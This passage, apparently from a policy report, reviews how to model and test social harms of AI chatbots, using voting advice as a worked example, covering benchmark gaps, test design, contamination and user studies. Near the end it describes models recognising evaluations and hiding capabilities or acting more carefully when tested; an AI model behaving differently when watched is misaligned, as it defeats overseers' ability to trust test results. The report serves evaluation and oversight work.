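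In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine risk models, while simulated experts provided estimates at scale. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The simulated experts' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but often lower for quantities, and the simulated experts expressed more certainty. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

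Work on other risks is less complete. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes estimates by Righetti (2025) of how much the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed a Bayesian network, with defences as nodes, for deciding when AI-enabled cyber threats cross a threshold.

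Several parts of this work also apply to harms without an attacker. A team can still write the pathway as a series of steps, estimate each one with and without AI, and consult experts using the same procedure. The team counts how many people are exposed and how often, instead of counting attackers and attempts. Exposure is usually easier to find out because companies count their users.

Other parts do not transfer. The cyber models use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to divide an attack into steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists yet even for harmful manipulation, and there is none for the behaviour of recruiters or voters either. Test scores are also harder to translate into risk. A system that does better on a hacking benchmark makes attackers more dangerous, whereas a chatbot that knows more about politics gives fewer skewed answers but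 may persuade more people with those it gives. A team modelling social harms should look separately for hazards that come from competence and from incompetence, as Wisakanto and colleagues do in the framework that Jackson's paper summarises.

The finding about quantities and probabilities doesn't guarantee that experts will agree on the voting chain. Most of its steps are shares, which can't exceed 100%, so experts may agree on them fairly well. But the following rate is a small share, so one expert could estimate 2% and another 20%, a tenfold difference.

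### Features of social harms that are hard to model

Social harms often consist of many small injuries. The standard calculation adds them up, so a thousand slight harms count the same as one harm a thousand times as large. This is roughly right for misdirected votes but can be badly wrong for job applications. An applicant with a one-in-ten chance of an interview at each of 20 employers has an 88% chance of at least one interview if the employers judge independently. If all 20 use the same model and it ranks her too low, she may get none, even though the average interview rate across all applicants hasn't changed. To detect this, the team has to count outcomes for each person as well as for each application.

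The baseline is difficult to set because people also made poor choices before chatbots existed. They relied on newspapers, relatives or questionnaires that match voters with parties, and some of this advice was skewed too. If 1,000 of the 3,000 voters would have chosen the same party anyway, the chatbot's added effect is 2,000 voters. The other 240,000 users received sound answers, and some of those who followed them probably chose a better match than they would have without the chatbot. Whether to subtract that benefit is partly a moral question, and the team should at least report the two figures separately. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also calls for a comparison with an older or smaller model, so the team needs to run the calculation once for each baseline.

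The baseline will also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues warn that, as AI becomes part of ordinary work, data on attacks carried out without AI will become scarce. Data on voters who haven't been exposed to AI will become scarce too, once AI-written summaries appear at the top of most search results. In some countries, a survey before the next election may be the last good chance to observe people who haven't asked an AI system anything about politics.

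Feedback between users and the model can make a one-time estimate out of date. Suppose voters and websites repeat the chatbot's skewed descriptions of small parties, and the next version learns from that text. If this raises the share of skewed answers by a quarter at each election, 20% becomes 25% and then 31%, and the 3,000 votes become 3,750 and then about 4,700. Other feedback loops reduce the effect. Voters who notice a mistake may stop asking the chatbot, and parties that notice the problem may publish clearer programmes. The team often can't predict which loop will be stronger, but it can list the loops, state whether each one raises or lowers the estimate, and set a date or an event, such as the release of a new version of the model, after which it will redo the estimate.

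Averages hide differences between groups. Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 users ask in a minority language, and 65% of them get skewed answers, compared with 15% of the rest. Then 19,500 minority-language users and 40,500 others get skewed answers, for a total of 60,000, the same 20% as in the first estimate. At a following rate of 5%, 975 minority-language users and 2,025 others cast a vote that doesn't match their views. The total is again 3,000, but someone who asks in the minority language is more than four times as likely to be affected. A team has to decide which groups to separate before it collects data, because it can't recover them from an average later.

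### Open problems

The paper by Jackson and colleagues is the fullest account of what specialists still disagree about. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and covers catastrophic misuse in the cyber and CBRN fields and some loss-of-control risks. It does not cover algorithmic bias or the displacement of workers, though Jackson and colleagues think some of its questions may apply to those too.

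Most current risk models assume that the steps are independent, which is rarely justified according to the paper. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45, so a team that wants to model the relationships properly has good reason to keep the number of steps small. Some participants doubted that more detail helps when data are poor, since it can give a false sense of accuracy.

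The total is also likely to be an underestimate, because no team can model every scenario. For example, the chatbot estimate of 3,000 votes omits voters whom a skewed answer persuaded to stay at home, because the pathway didn't include them. Such a total is useful for comparing remedies or deciding what to study next, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe.

Participants broadly agreed that the field needs several models of the same risk, built on different assumptions. If the same remedy works best in all of them, that is useful to know even when their estimates of the total risk differ widely. This is hard to arrange for sociotechnical risks because one consortium holds the contract, but the consortium could build two models itself. For instance, it could use the chain above and a second estimate based on post-election surveys asking voters what changed their minds.

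The biggest gap is validation. Modellers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but they have no such records for AI-enabled catastrophes. Predictions about social harms are easier to check, because elections take place on known dates and employers reject applicants every day, so a team can write down its prediction and compare it with what happens. Attribution remains a problem because many things influence a vote, but the team would find out within weeks if its estimate of how many people consult a chatbot was wrong. The paper also recommends keeping a running record of the assumptions behind each number, so that the team knows which ones to revisit when something changes. The team could easily add this record to the evidence table from the workshop.

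Some participants wanted providers to build at least a basic risk model and outsiders to check or extend it. The paper also opposes letting one organisation help a developer and later audit it. To share results safely, participants suggested releasing a risk model's structure more widely than its exact values. The AI Office could similarly publish the pathway from the consortium's work but not the private tests.

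A small group of people wrote this literature. SaferAI's staff wrote most or all of the papers on method and on cyber attacks, and several of them co-wrote the open-problems paper. Agreement among these works that AI risks need quantitative models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be. SaferAI also sells this kind of expertise to governments, though it is some reassurance that it is candid about the limits of its own numbers.

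### Whether a number can describe a breach of rights

Estimating the probability and severity of harm is open to serious objection when the harm is a breach of fundamental rights. A right belongs to each person, so a breach doesn't become acceptable because it is rare or because other people gain. If a model ranks Roma applicants lower, the average expected harm across all applicants may be tiny, but the Roma applicants have still suffered discrimination. Severity also has no natural unit, so nobody can say how many misdirected votes equal one discriminatory rejection. Finally, lawyers assess a limit on a right by asking whether it has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, and an expected value doesn't settle those questions.

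One reply is that the Code lets signatories express their estimates as scores or in words, so a team can call a breach "critical" without converting it into euros. That solves the problem of units, but not the deeper worry that a low probability will excuse a grave breach. A rare but severe breach of rights still looks tolerable on a matrix of likelihood and severity.

A better reply is to separate measuring a harm from weighing it. How many people a practice affects, which groups they belong to and how much worse they fare are matters of fact, and courts already accept statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. The objection applies to the next step, when the team multiplies those figures by a severity score and adds the result to something else.

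Another reply is that a regulator could rule out some breaches whatever their expected value, as older industries do with unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines firm guarantees against such events with probability estimates for the rest. Jackson and colleagues trace similar "red lines" to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. But nobody can guarantee that a language model will never discriminate, because nobody understands its workings well enough, a problem Touzet and colleagues concede for advanced AI in general. An absolute rule would therefore have to apply to something the provider controls, such as the decision to release a model for recruitment despite knowing that one group fares worse.

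Defenders of numbers can also point out that harms without them tend to get less attention. If cyber attacks come with an estimate in billions and discrimination is only described in words, a busy official may well deal with the cyber attacks first. But Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", in which people give too much weight to figures because they look precise. A poorly supported number for a breach of rights could therefore do more harm than an honest description in words.

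The objection seems right about severity and about trading one person's rights against another's benefits, but much weaker about probability. So a team should probably report how many people in each group a model affects and how likely each is to be harmed, and present a legal assessment alongside those figures without merging them into one score. In the voting example, suppose the provider's correction cut the total from 3,000 misdirected votes to 2,000 but still left 975 minority-language users affected. A single score would improve by a third, even though the risk to minority-language users had gone from about four times that of everyone else to more than eight times.

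## Testing the model: existing benchmarks and new tests

A team can measure the share of the chatbot's answers that are skewed, which is one step of the voting-advice risk model, without involving voters. The workshop's first estimate was 20%, the low end of a 20–50% range. To replace that estimate with a measurement, the team has to define the behaviour, choose prompts and languages, set the conditions of use, write a scoring rule and check the scorers.

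### From a step in the risk model to a test

Workshop participants described the harm as a skewed answer leading someone to vote for a party that matches their views less well. A test needs a more precise definition, such as "An answer is skewed if it recommends a party that agrees with the user on clearly fewer issues than the best-matching party does." To apply this, the team needs an outside record of what the parties stand for. Suppose political scientists read the programmes of eight parties and record each party's position on 30 statements, such as "The state should build more social housing". The team gives each made-up voter a position on the same statements, and the best match is the party that shares the most positions with that voter. The numbers in this example are invented.

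The team also needs to define "clearly" as a number. If the best match shares 24 positions with the voter and the chatbot names a party that shares 23, few people would call the advice skewed. The result depends on how large a gap the team requires. For example, 34% of answers might name a party other than the best match, but only 20% might name one that shares at least three fewer positions. The team should choose the gap before it sees the results, and also report the share of skewed answers at other gaps. It should record which party gained and which lost from each skewed answer.

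Made-up voters are more realistic if their combinations of opinions come from an election survey. Copying each party's own positions is quicker and leaves no dispute about the right answer, but few real voters agree with one party on everything. Real voters also write short messages like "I rent, I'm worried about crime, who should I vote for?" rather than listing 30 opinions. Several parties may suit that message, so the scoring rule has to accept any party that fits the views the user gave.

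With 400 voters, three wordings and two languages, a full run produces 2,400 answers. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the team asks each question three times and collects 7,200 answers. In the risk model, 15% of answers in the majority language and 65% in the minority language were skewed. The test has equal numbers of answers in the two languages, so a plain average gives 40%. But only one user in ten asks in the minority language, and weighting by use brings the figure back to 20%. The team should use the weighted figure in the risk model and report the separate rates for each language alongside it.

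The conditions of use include the model version, whether the model can search the web, the product's instructions to it, and the account's country. The team should also record the date, because companies update their chatbots and parties publish programmes during the campaign.

The scoring rule must cover answers that don't name exactly one party. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 300 recommend no party and 200 are skewed. The skewed share is 20% of all answers but 29% of those that name a party. The 20% figure belongs in the risk model, because the model's preceding step counts everyone who asks. For answers that list three parties, the team might score only the first, or count the answer as skewed only if none of the three fits. Either rule is defensible, but the team has to choose one before seeing the results.

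Finally, two people independently score a sample of 200 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Raw agreement overstates their consistency because some of it happens by chance. If each marks 20% of answers as skewed, they will agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two scorers agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Frequent disagreement is usually caused by a vague scoring rule, which the team should rewrite before scoring a new sample.

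### Construct validity

A team can do all of this carefully and still produce a test with low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures. The voting test might instead measure how well a chatbot handles a long list of opinions, how much it has learned about small parties, or how readily it names a party at all.

Two experiments can help distinguish between these explanations. The team can instruct the chatbot to favour one party and rerun the test. If the measured skew hardly rises, the test is not sensitive to the behaviour it is supposed to detect. The team can also put all eight parties' positions into the prompt. If the skew falls from 20% to 5%, most of it came from missing knowledge. If it stays at 20%, the chatbot is bad at matching or leans towards certain parties, and better training data about small parties wouldn't help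 much.

The team should also compare the test with the judgement of political scientists, who could read 100 full conversations without seeing the 30 statements and mark the ones they consider skewed. If their choices differ a lot from the test's results, the definition of skew is at fault. For example, some people vote for their second choice to keep another party out of government, and the test would count an answer that suits them well as skewed. Because the test measures how well advice fits party programmes, the team should describe the result in those words.

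### What existing benchmarks cover

The Commission asked its contractors to fit existing public tests into the risk framework and to write new ones. Public tests cost little to run, and evaluators have already used many of them on older models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the best-known tests measure what the Code of Practice covers.

Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks that these companies commonly report and that might be relevant to the Code. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Human experts took a sample of 597 and labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests, using the Code's list. Three language models labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the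 experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then used it to label all the questions.

| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
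| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the four specified risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions cover harmful manipulation, 1.7% CBRN, 0.8% cyber offence and 0.4% loss of control. The first figure is misleading because it includes questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation itself. A question can also carry several labels, so the 88.2% probably counts some questions more than once. Very little in these benchmarks would help an evaluator test whether a chatbot manipulates voters.

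The large question counts for hallucination and bias also overstate how well benchmarks cover these risks. More than 88,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. They were counted because a wrong answer to a factual question was classed as a hallucination. This is a failure of construct validity, because it confuses not knowing with making something up. Prandi and colleagues regard the 738 questions from TruthfulQA, written to elicit common falsehoods, as a much better test.

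One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the questions on bias. It describes ambiguous situations and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes to interpret them. Prandi and colleagues praise its depth, but note that it covers only nine protected characteristics, takes a mainly Western view of them, and leaves out combinations such as race and gender. Its questions are short puzzles, so a good score is weak evidence about how a model will rank job applicants.

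The study's list of 13 capabilities leaves out the one in the final Code most relevant here, which concerns fundamental rights. The study also covers only six benchmarks, and companies commission confidential tests that never appear in their public documents. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their finding is best read as a measure of the evidence available to outsiders.

Other reviews suggest that the gap extends beyond benchmarks. Google DeepMind (2023) sorted published evaluations of generative AI into the three levels proposed by Weidinger and colleagues, and found that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. That count is old, but Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, found a similar pattern in ten audits that companies ran on their own models. The audits focused on stopping hostile users in hypothetical scenarios.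 They contained little about real uses in education, creative work or public policy, and used AI models to approximate the effects on people.

### The EuroSafeAI index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team can build a systemic-risk index from public tests alone. Its EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index sorts 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the four specified risks and scores 18 models from 0 to 100, where a higher score is safer.

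Each item goes through three stages. The model first answers the published version, which doesn't count towards the score because the model may have seen it in training. It then answers altered versions, which change the wording, formality or framing, or add a request to reconsider the answer. In the last stage, another language model places the request in an invented workplace situation with instructions, documents and earlier messages. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna grade the responses separately.

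The website shows either a model's average score or its worst-case score, which counts only its weakest answer to each item. Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than average scores. Part of this gap would appear even if failures were random, since a model that failed one condition in 20 at random would fail at least one of five conditions on 23% of the items. The worst-case score is still useful for finding weak spots, but it can be compared fairly only between models tested under the same number of conditions.

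Visitors can also choose how heavily a model's general capability counts against it. With safety score *s*, capability score *c* and weight *w*, the result is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets 80 at a weight of 0, about 63 at 0.5, and 50 at 1. This is a crude version of the AI Act's idea that risk is linked to capability, and the method does not show which weight is right.

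For a team working on social harms, the index's omissions matter more than its scores. It has no separate category for discrimination, privacy, mental health, economic security or concentration of power, all of which the Code lists as examples of possible systemic risks. Its method also suits requests that are harmful in themselves, such as asking for propaganda, better than harmless requests that get harmful answers. For example, a model could refuse every dangerous request in the index and still direct a voter to the wrong party when she asks which one suits her.

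Emmerson and colleagues present the index as a summary of available evidence and warn that it doesn't measure legal compliance. Users may miss this warning. In a survey of 21 people, 20 reported understanding what the score meant, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent.

### Tests of the chatbots that people use

Because the public benchmarks leave these gaps, a team that wants to measure a social harm will usually have to write its own test. The closest real counterpart to the voting example is the Dutch data protection authority's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat before the general election of October 2025. According to Kroet, the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voting profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. It compared their answers with those of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online questionnaires that match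 voters with parties.

The same two parties came out on top in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one of the chatbots, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025). They were the far-right PVV (30%) and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA (25%), according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

The 56% measures how concentrated the advice was, not the share of answers that were skewed. A chatbot could spread its recommendations evenly across all the parties and still give most users the wrong one. But the test's design allows a rough lower limit on that share. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, and each had the same number of profiles, so the two leading parties should have come first in about 13% of cases. If each profile's own party was the right answer, at least 43% of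 the answers named the wrong party. That is near the top of the 20% to 50% range in the invented risk model, even though the profiles should have been fairly easy to place.

The authority ran another test before the 2026 municipal elections. This time it found that the chatbots systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*. The national test would have missed this, because local parties don't stand in national elections.

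The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested a different harm on a much larger scale. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists scored more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

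*AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, published by The News, reports that 81% of responses had a problem of some kind. All three percentages describe the same answers, and a headline writer could truthfully use any of them. The study avoids the worst of this problem because its scorers had criteria to follow. The BBC and EBU also published a companion toolkit that sorts the faults into types other teams could use, including an over-confident tone, refusal to answer legitimate questions, and answers that change with the wording of the prompt or flatter the user.

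Every assistant in the EBU's study made errors, but they didn't make them equally often. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reported that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, mostly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The results therefore only partly support the conclusion in the EBU's press release (EBU, 2025) that the problem is not tied to language, market or assistant. The evidence on languages is even weaker, because 3,000 answers spread evenly over 14 languages and four assistants make only about 54 for each combination.

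The journalists were well qualified to judge news, but they also had an interest in the result. AI assistants compete with broadcasters for audiences, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce the law more strictly. The scores may still be right, but a regulator that wanted to rely on them could have people from outside the media rescore a sample.

TNO, the Dutch research organisation in the sociotechnical consortium, has built a Dutch benchmark for bias. In TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026), its consultant Marianne Witte-Schaaphok explains that her colleagues created the benchmark to capture Dutch prejudices and then improved it through crowdsourcing. She thinks a universal standard of fairness is hard to create because fairness depends on culture and context. The article does not report the benchmark's size or any results, so it is hard to judge how well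 the benchmark works. But the method suits the consortium's problem because members of the public can supply stereotypes that an American test would never include, although repeating it in 24 languages would be expensive.

### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3 of the Code, in Zacherl's edition, sets the standard for tests that signatories run during a full risk assessment. It doesn't bind the AI Office's contractors, but a provider could easily dismiss a finding from a test that fell short of the standard its own tests had to meet. The standard covers three qualities.

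| Quality | Examples in the Code | In the voting-advice test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity: the result is accurate within the test setting | Large samples, repeated runs, blind scoring, keeping test items out of training data | 7,200 answers; scorers who don't know which chatbot wrote them |
| External validity: the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | Documenting how the test differs from real use | A list of what made-up voters lack, such as follow-up questions |
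| Reproducibility: others can obtain consistent results | Giving the AI Office the data, code and methods | A second team that reruns the prompts and rescores the answers |

Construct validity is not one of the three criteria, and a test can do well on all of them without it. MMLU, for example, has many questions and anyone can rerun it, but it is a poor test of hallucination. A team should therefore also argue in writing that its test measures the harm it is meant to assess.

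The Code also requires strong "elicitation", which means working hard to bring out everything a model can do or tends to do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. This guards against a false finding of safety in areas such as cyber offence, where an attacker will put in the same effort. For voting advice, however, it can make a model look safer than it is, because an evaluator who writes a careful prompt and tells the chatbot to check every party's programme will get less skewed answers than an ordinary voter does. The Code also requires signatories to match the context in which they expect people to use the model, and for most social harms this requirement should take priority.

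Evaluation teams also need technical skill and knowledge of the subject, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Signatories must include open-ended testing, in which people explore the model without a fixed script. Before anyone designed a test for it, a few local party members chatting freely with the chatbot might have discovered that it neglected local parties. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a search finds nobody qualified.

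### The bare model or the product

The AI Act's duties apply to the model, but voters use a product, in which a company has added its own instructions (the system prompt) and often a web search. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, points out that whether a model treats people fairly depends on the context, which the provider of a general-purpose model often doesn't know in advance. The paper argues for looking beyond the model itself to the risks that arise in whole systems and in society.

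A team can test both and compare them. Suppose it runs the voting test in four versions, weighting the languages as before.

| | No web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| **No system prompt** | 30% skewed | 21% skewed |
| **With system prompt** | 29% skewed | 20% skewed |

The finished product, at the bottom right, gives skewed answers 20% of the time, which is the figure the risk model needs. The rest of the table shows where the skew comes from. The company's instructions make almost no difference, while web search removes about a third of the skewed answers, presumably because the chatbot can look up small parties. But another company might build a voting assistant on the same model without paying for search, and its users would get skewed advice 30% of the time. The legal definition of systemic risk requires this kind of spread along the value chain, and testing only the finished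 product would not reveal it.

Testing the bare model also has drawbacks. Few voters use it directly, and its answers can be erratic without instructions. A provider could fairly object to a finding based on a version few people use, or on another company's product, whose faults the provider can't correct. An investigator therefore needs results for at least one common product and for the model beneath it. The AI Office may need the provider's cooperation to test the underlying model, since outsiders can't always switch off a chatbot's instructions or search.

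### Private tests and public tests

The Commission wants its new tests to stay private, mainly so that providers can't train models on the answers. Prandi and colleagues point to OpenAI's technical report, which confirms that GPT-4's training included data from two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because companies collect training data from the web, where public tests are available.

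But outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes. If the political scientists had recorded a small party's housing policy wrongly, the party would notice at once on a public website, while in a secret file the mistake could count against every model for years. Outsiders also have to trust the AI Office's description of what it measured. This matters more for social harms than for chemistry, because people disagree about what counts as skewed or discriminatory, and a regulator that decides such questions in secret will look partisan to those it rules against.

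The team could sensibly publish its definition, scoring rule and record of party positions, along with perhaps a tenth of the prompts as samples, and keep the made-up voters and the exact wordings of the other prompts secret. Members of the scientific panel could inspect the secret material in confidence. Voting tests have an advantage because parties write new programmes for each election, so the team can release the whole test after polling day and write another for the next election.

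Test prompts are also hard to keep secret once testing begins, because the evaluator has to send them to the provider's computers. Under the Code, signatories promise independent outside evaluators that they won't train models on test runs without permission. It isn't clear that this covers the Commission's contractors, and companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, have made no such promise. The AI Office would do better to get each provider to agree in writing to delete the test traffic, or to run the model on computers where the provider can't read the prompts.

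### How tests go wrong

Private tests are meant to prevent contamination. One sign of contamination is that a model does well on the published wording of an item but badly on a paraphrase. Emmerson and colleagues found that rewording safety benchmarks and making the other simple alterations changed the average score by less than four points for each of the 18 models. This is weak evidence against contamination, because a model that has learned to refuse a published request will often refuse a paraphrase too. A stronger sign of contamination is that a model repeats a mistake in the test's official answers, which it would be very unlikely to do by reasoning.

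A test is saturated when nearly every model gets the same very good score. Witte-Schaaphok reports that some models already score 100% on certain benchmarks. This is a particular problem under the AI Act, because one plausible reading of "systemic risk" requires comparing the newest models with older ones. If the made-up voters all copy a party's programme exactly, an old model and a new one may both give perfect advice, and the team would conclude that they pose the same risk. The team can avoid this by trying the test on an old model and a new one before settling on the items, and adding voters with mixed views if the scores are close together.

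Translation can change a prompt's meaning. An American who calls herself "liberal" usually leans left, but in Dutch politics the word describes parties that favour free markets. A prompt translated word for word would describe a different voter, and the test could mark the chatbot's sound advice to that voter as skewed. Rewording a prompt within one language can also change what it tests. When Emmerson and colleagues had a person compare reworded items with the originals, the paraphrases kept the same harm in seven of eight items for cyber offence but only four of eight for manipulation. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that social harms depend heavily on wording.

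Far worse results in one language than in the others are a warning sign of bad translation, as with the 65% in the voting example. If bad translation caused half of that figure, the minority-language rate would be about twice the majority rate instead of more than four times. The team should have native speakers write the prompts from a description of each voter, then ask other native speakers which opinions the prompts express.

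Automated graders save a lot of money, but they can share the faults of the model they grade. A grader that lacks information about small parties will pass advice that ignores them. Emmerson and colleagues' figures on manipulation contain a possible case of shared judgement. The two AI graders agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.84) but less closely with the human scorers (0.66 and 0.71), who reached 0.79 with each other. The human sample was again small, at about 50 answers, but the pattern is a reason not to treat agreement between two AI graders as proof that both are right.

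The graders also came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest scores on the index. The human check gives no particular reason to suspect favouritism, although 95 answers spread over nine companies are too few to rule it out. For voting advice, the safest solution is to limit the grader to identifying the party that an answer recommends. An ordinary program can then compare that party with the political scientists' record.

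Models may also behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. The Code lists a model's ability to recognise an evaluation among the possible sources of risk, and requires signatories to use methods that make a model less likely to hide what it can do. Results can mislead even when the model isn't hiding anything, because it may have learned to be more careful with questions that look like an exam. One sign is a score that changes when the same request arrives in a realistic setting. In the EuroSafeAI index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the published items and 52 in the invented workplace situations, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91. The added context also puts pressure on the model to comply, so recognition of the test isn't the only possible explanation.

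Four hundred neat lists of 30 opinions look very much like a test. The team can make the voting prompts more natural by copying the length, spelling mistakes and digressions of real questions that volunteers have agreed to share. It could also send them from ordinary accounts at ordinary speed so that the company can't recognise the traffic. That would make it harder to keep the test private, because the company can't delete test prompts it can't identify.

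## Studying users and watching models after release

The least certain step in the voting-advice risk model is how many voters follow a skewed answer. Evaluators have to study people to measure this, because tests of the model alone can't. The same is true of emotional dependence, since a test can detect flattery but can't show whether flattered users come to depend on the chatbot.

Among the studies that the AI Office can order from its contractors on demand, red-teaming suits the step about skewed answers, since testers can look for questions that make the chatbot favour a party. It reveals little about whether users follow the chatbot's advice, because the testers know they are trying to make the system fail. An uplift study, which compares people with and without the model, can measure following, trust or dependence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*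 (2026) points out that "uplift" implies an improvement, but a team studying voting advice is looking for people who end up worse off.

The table lists the main designs and roughly how long each takes. Costs rise from interviews to long trials. Logs and simulations are cheap to analyse, but getting logs requires a provider's cooperation, and simulations must be checked against results from real people.

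| Design | What it could add on voting advice | Rough time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | How voters use the answers | 1–2 months |
| Surveys | How many voters ask a chatbot | 1–2 months |
| Short randomised experiment | How many follow a skewed answer | 3–6 months |
| Longer trial | Whether regular users trust the advice more | 9–18 months |
| Usage logs | What voters really ask, and in which languages | Days, once the provider agrees |
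| Simulated voters | Faults in a questionnaire before real voters see it | Days |

### Interviews and surveys

Twenty or thirty interviews can reveal that the risk model has the wrong steps. For example, some voters may ask a chatbot only which parties to rule out, or forward its answer to relatives who never asked. Interviews can't show how common each behaviour is, but a survey can. If 8% of 2,000 randomly chosen voters have asked a chatbot which party to choose, the true share probably lies between 6.8% and 9.2%. Replacing the workshop's range of 5–15% with this narrower one would by itself cut the spread of the final estimate from 75-fold to about 34-fold.

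People are less reliable about what influenced them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. A voter who reports following a chatbot's advice may already have favoured the party it named.

Surveying the same people again later shows how they change, but many don't come back. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 (37.1%) answered again about a year later. Sustained use of chatbots for company predicted lower well-being, partly because it went with less human contact. The result was similar when the researchers excluded the 108 respondents who had given up chatbots altogether by then. They also adjusted for the people who didn't return, but any such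 adjustment depends on assumptions about them, and the people the app harmed most might have been the most likely to drop out. At the same return rate, a team that wants 1,000 people after a year has to start with about 2,700.

### Short experiments

To measure a chatbot's effects on people, researchers have to assign people to it at random. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then matched them with an AI model instructed to persuade them, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI model that chatted about a non-political topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes,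 they rated the proposal again.

The AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online recruits did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI model gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

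Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Voters may therefore not notice when a chatbot misdescribes a party.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants in the opinion experiments rated the proposals again, and the AI models' effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If voters' willingness to follow advice faded in the same way, skewed answers given ten months before an election would misdirect fewer than 500 voters instead of 3,000, while answers given the evening before would have nearly their full effect.

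A team can't use these figures directly in the voting pathway. The AI models had instructions to persuade, while the chatbot in the example may only be badly informed, which probably makes it less persuasive. But a voter who asks for advice may be more receptive than a paid participant who didn't ask for it. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the effect on which candidate people choose may differ.

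A dedicated experiment could compare voters who use the chatbot with voters who use an online questionnaire, although the questionnaire is not a neutral standard. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice site, in which small choices about questions and scoring substantially changed the recommendations. The team should also balance the groups by party before the experiment starts. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) balanced its groups by party and by trust in AI, and questioned participants again after at least a month.

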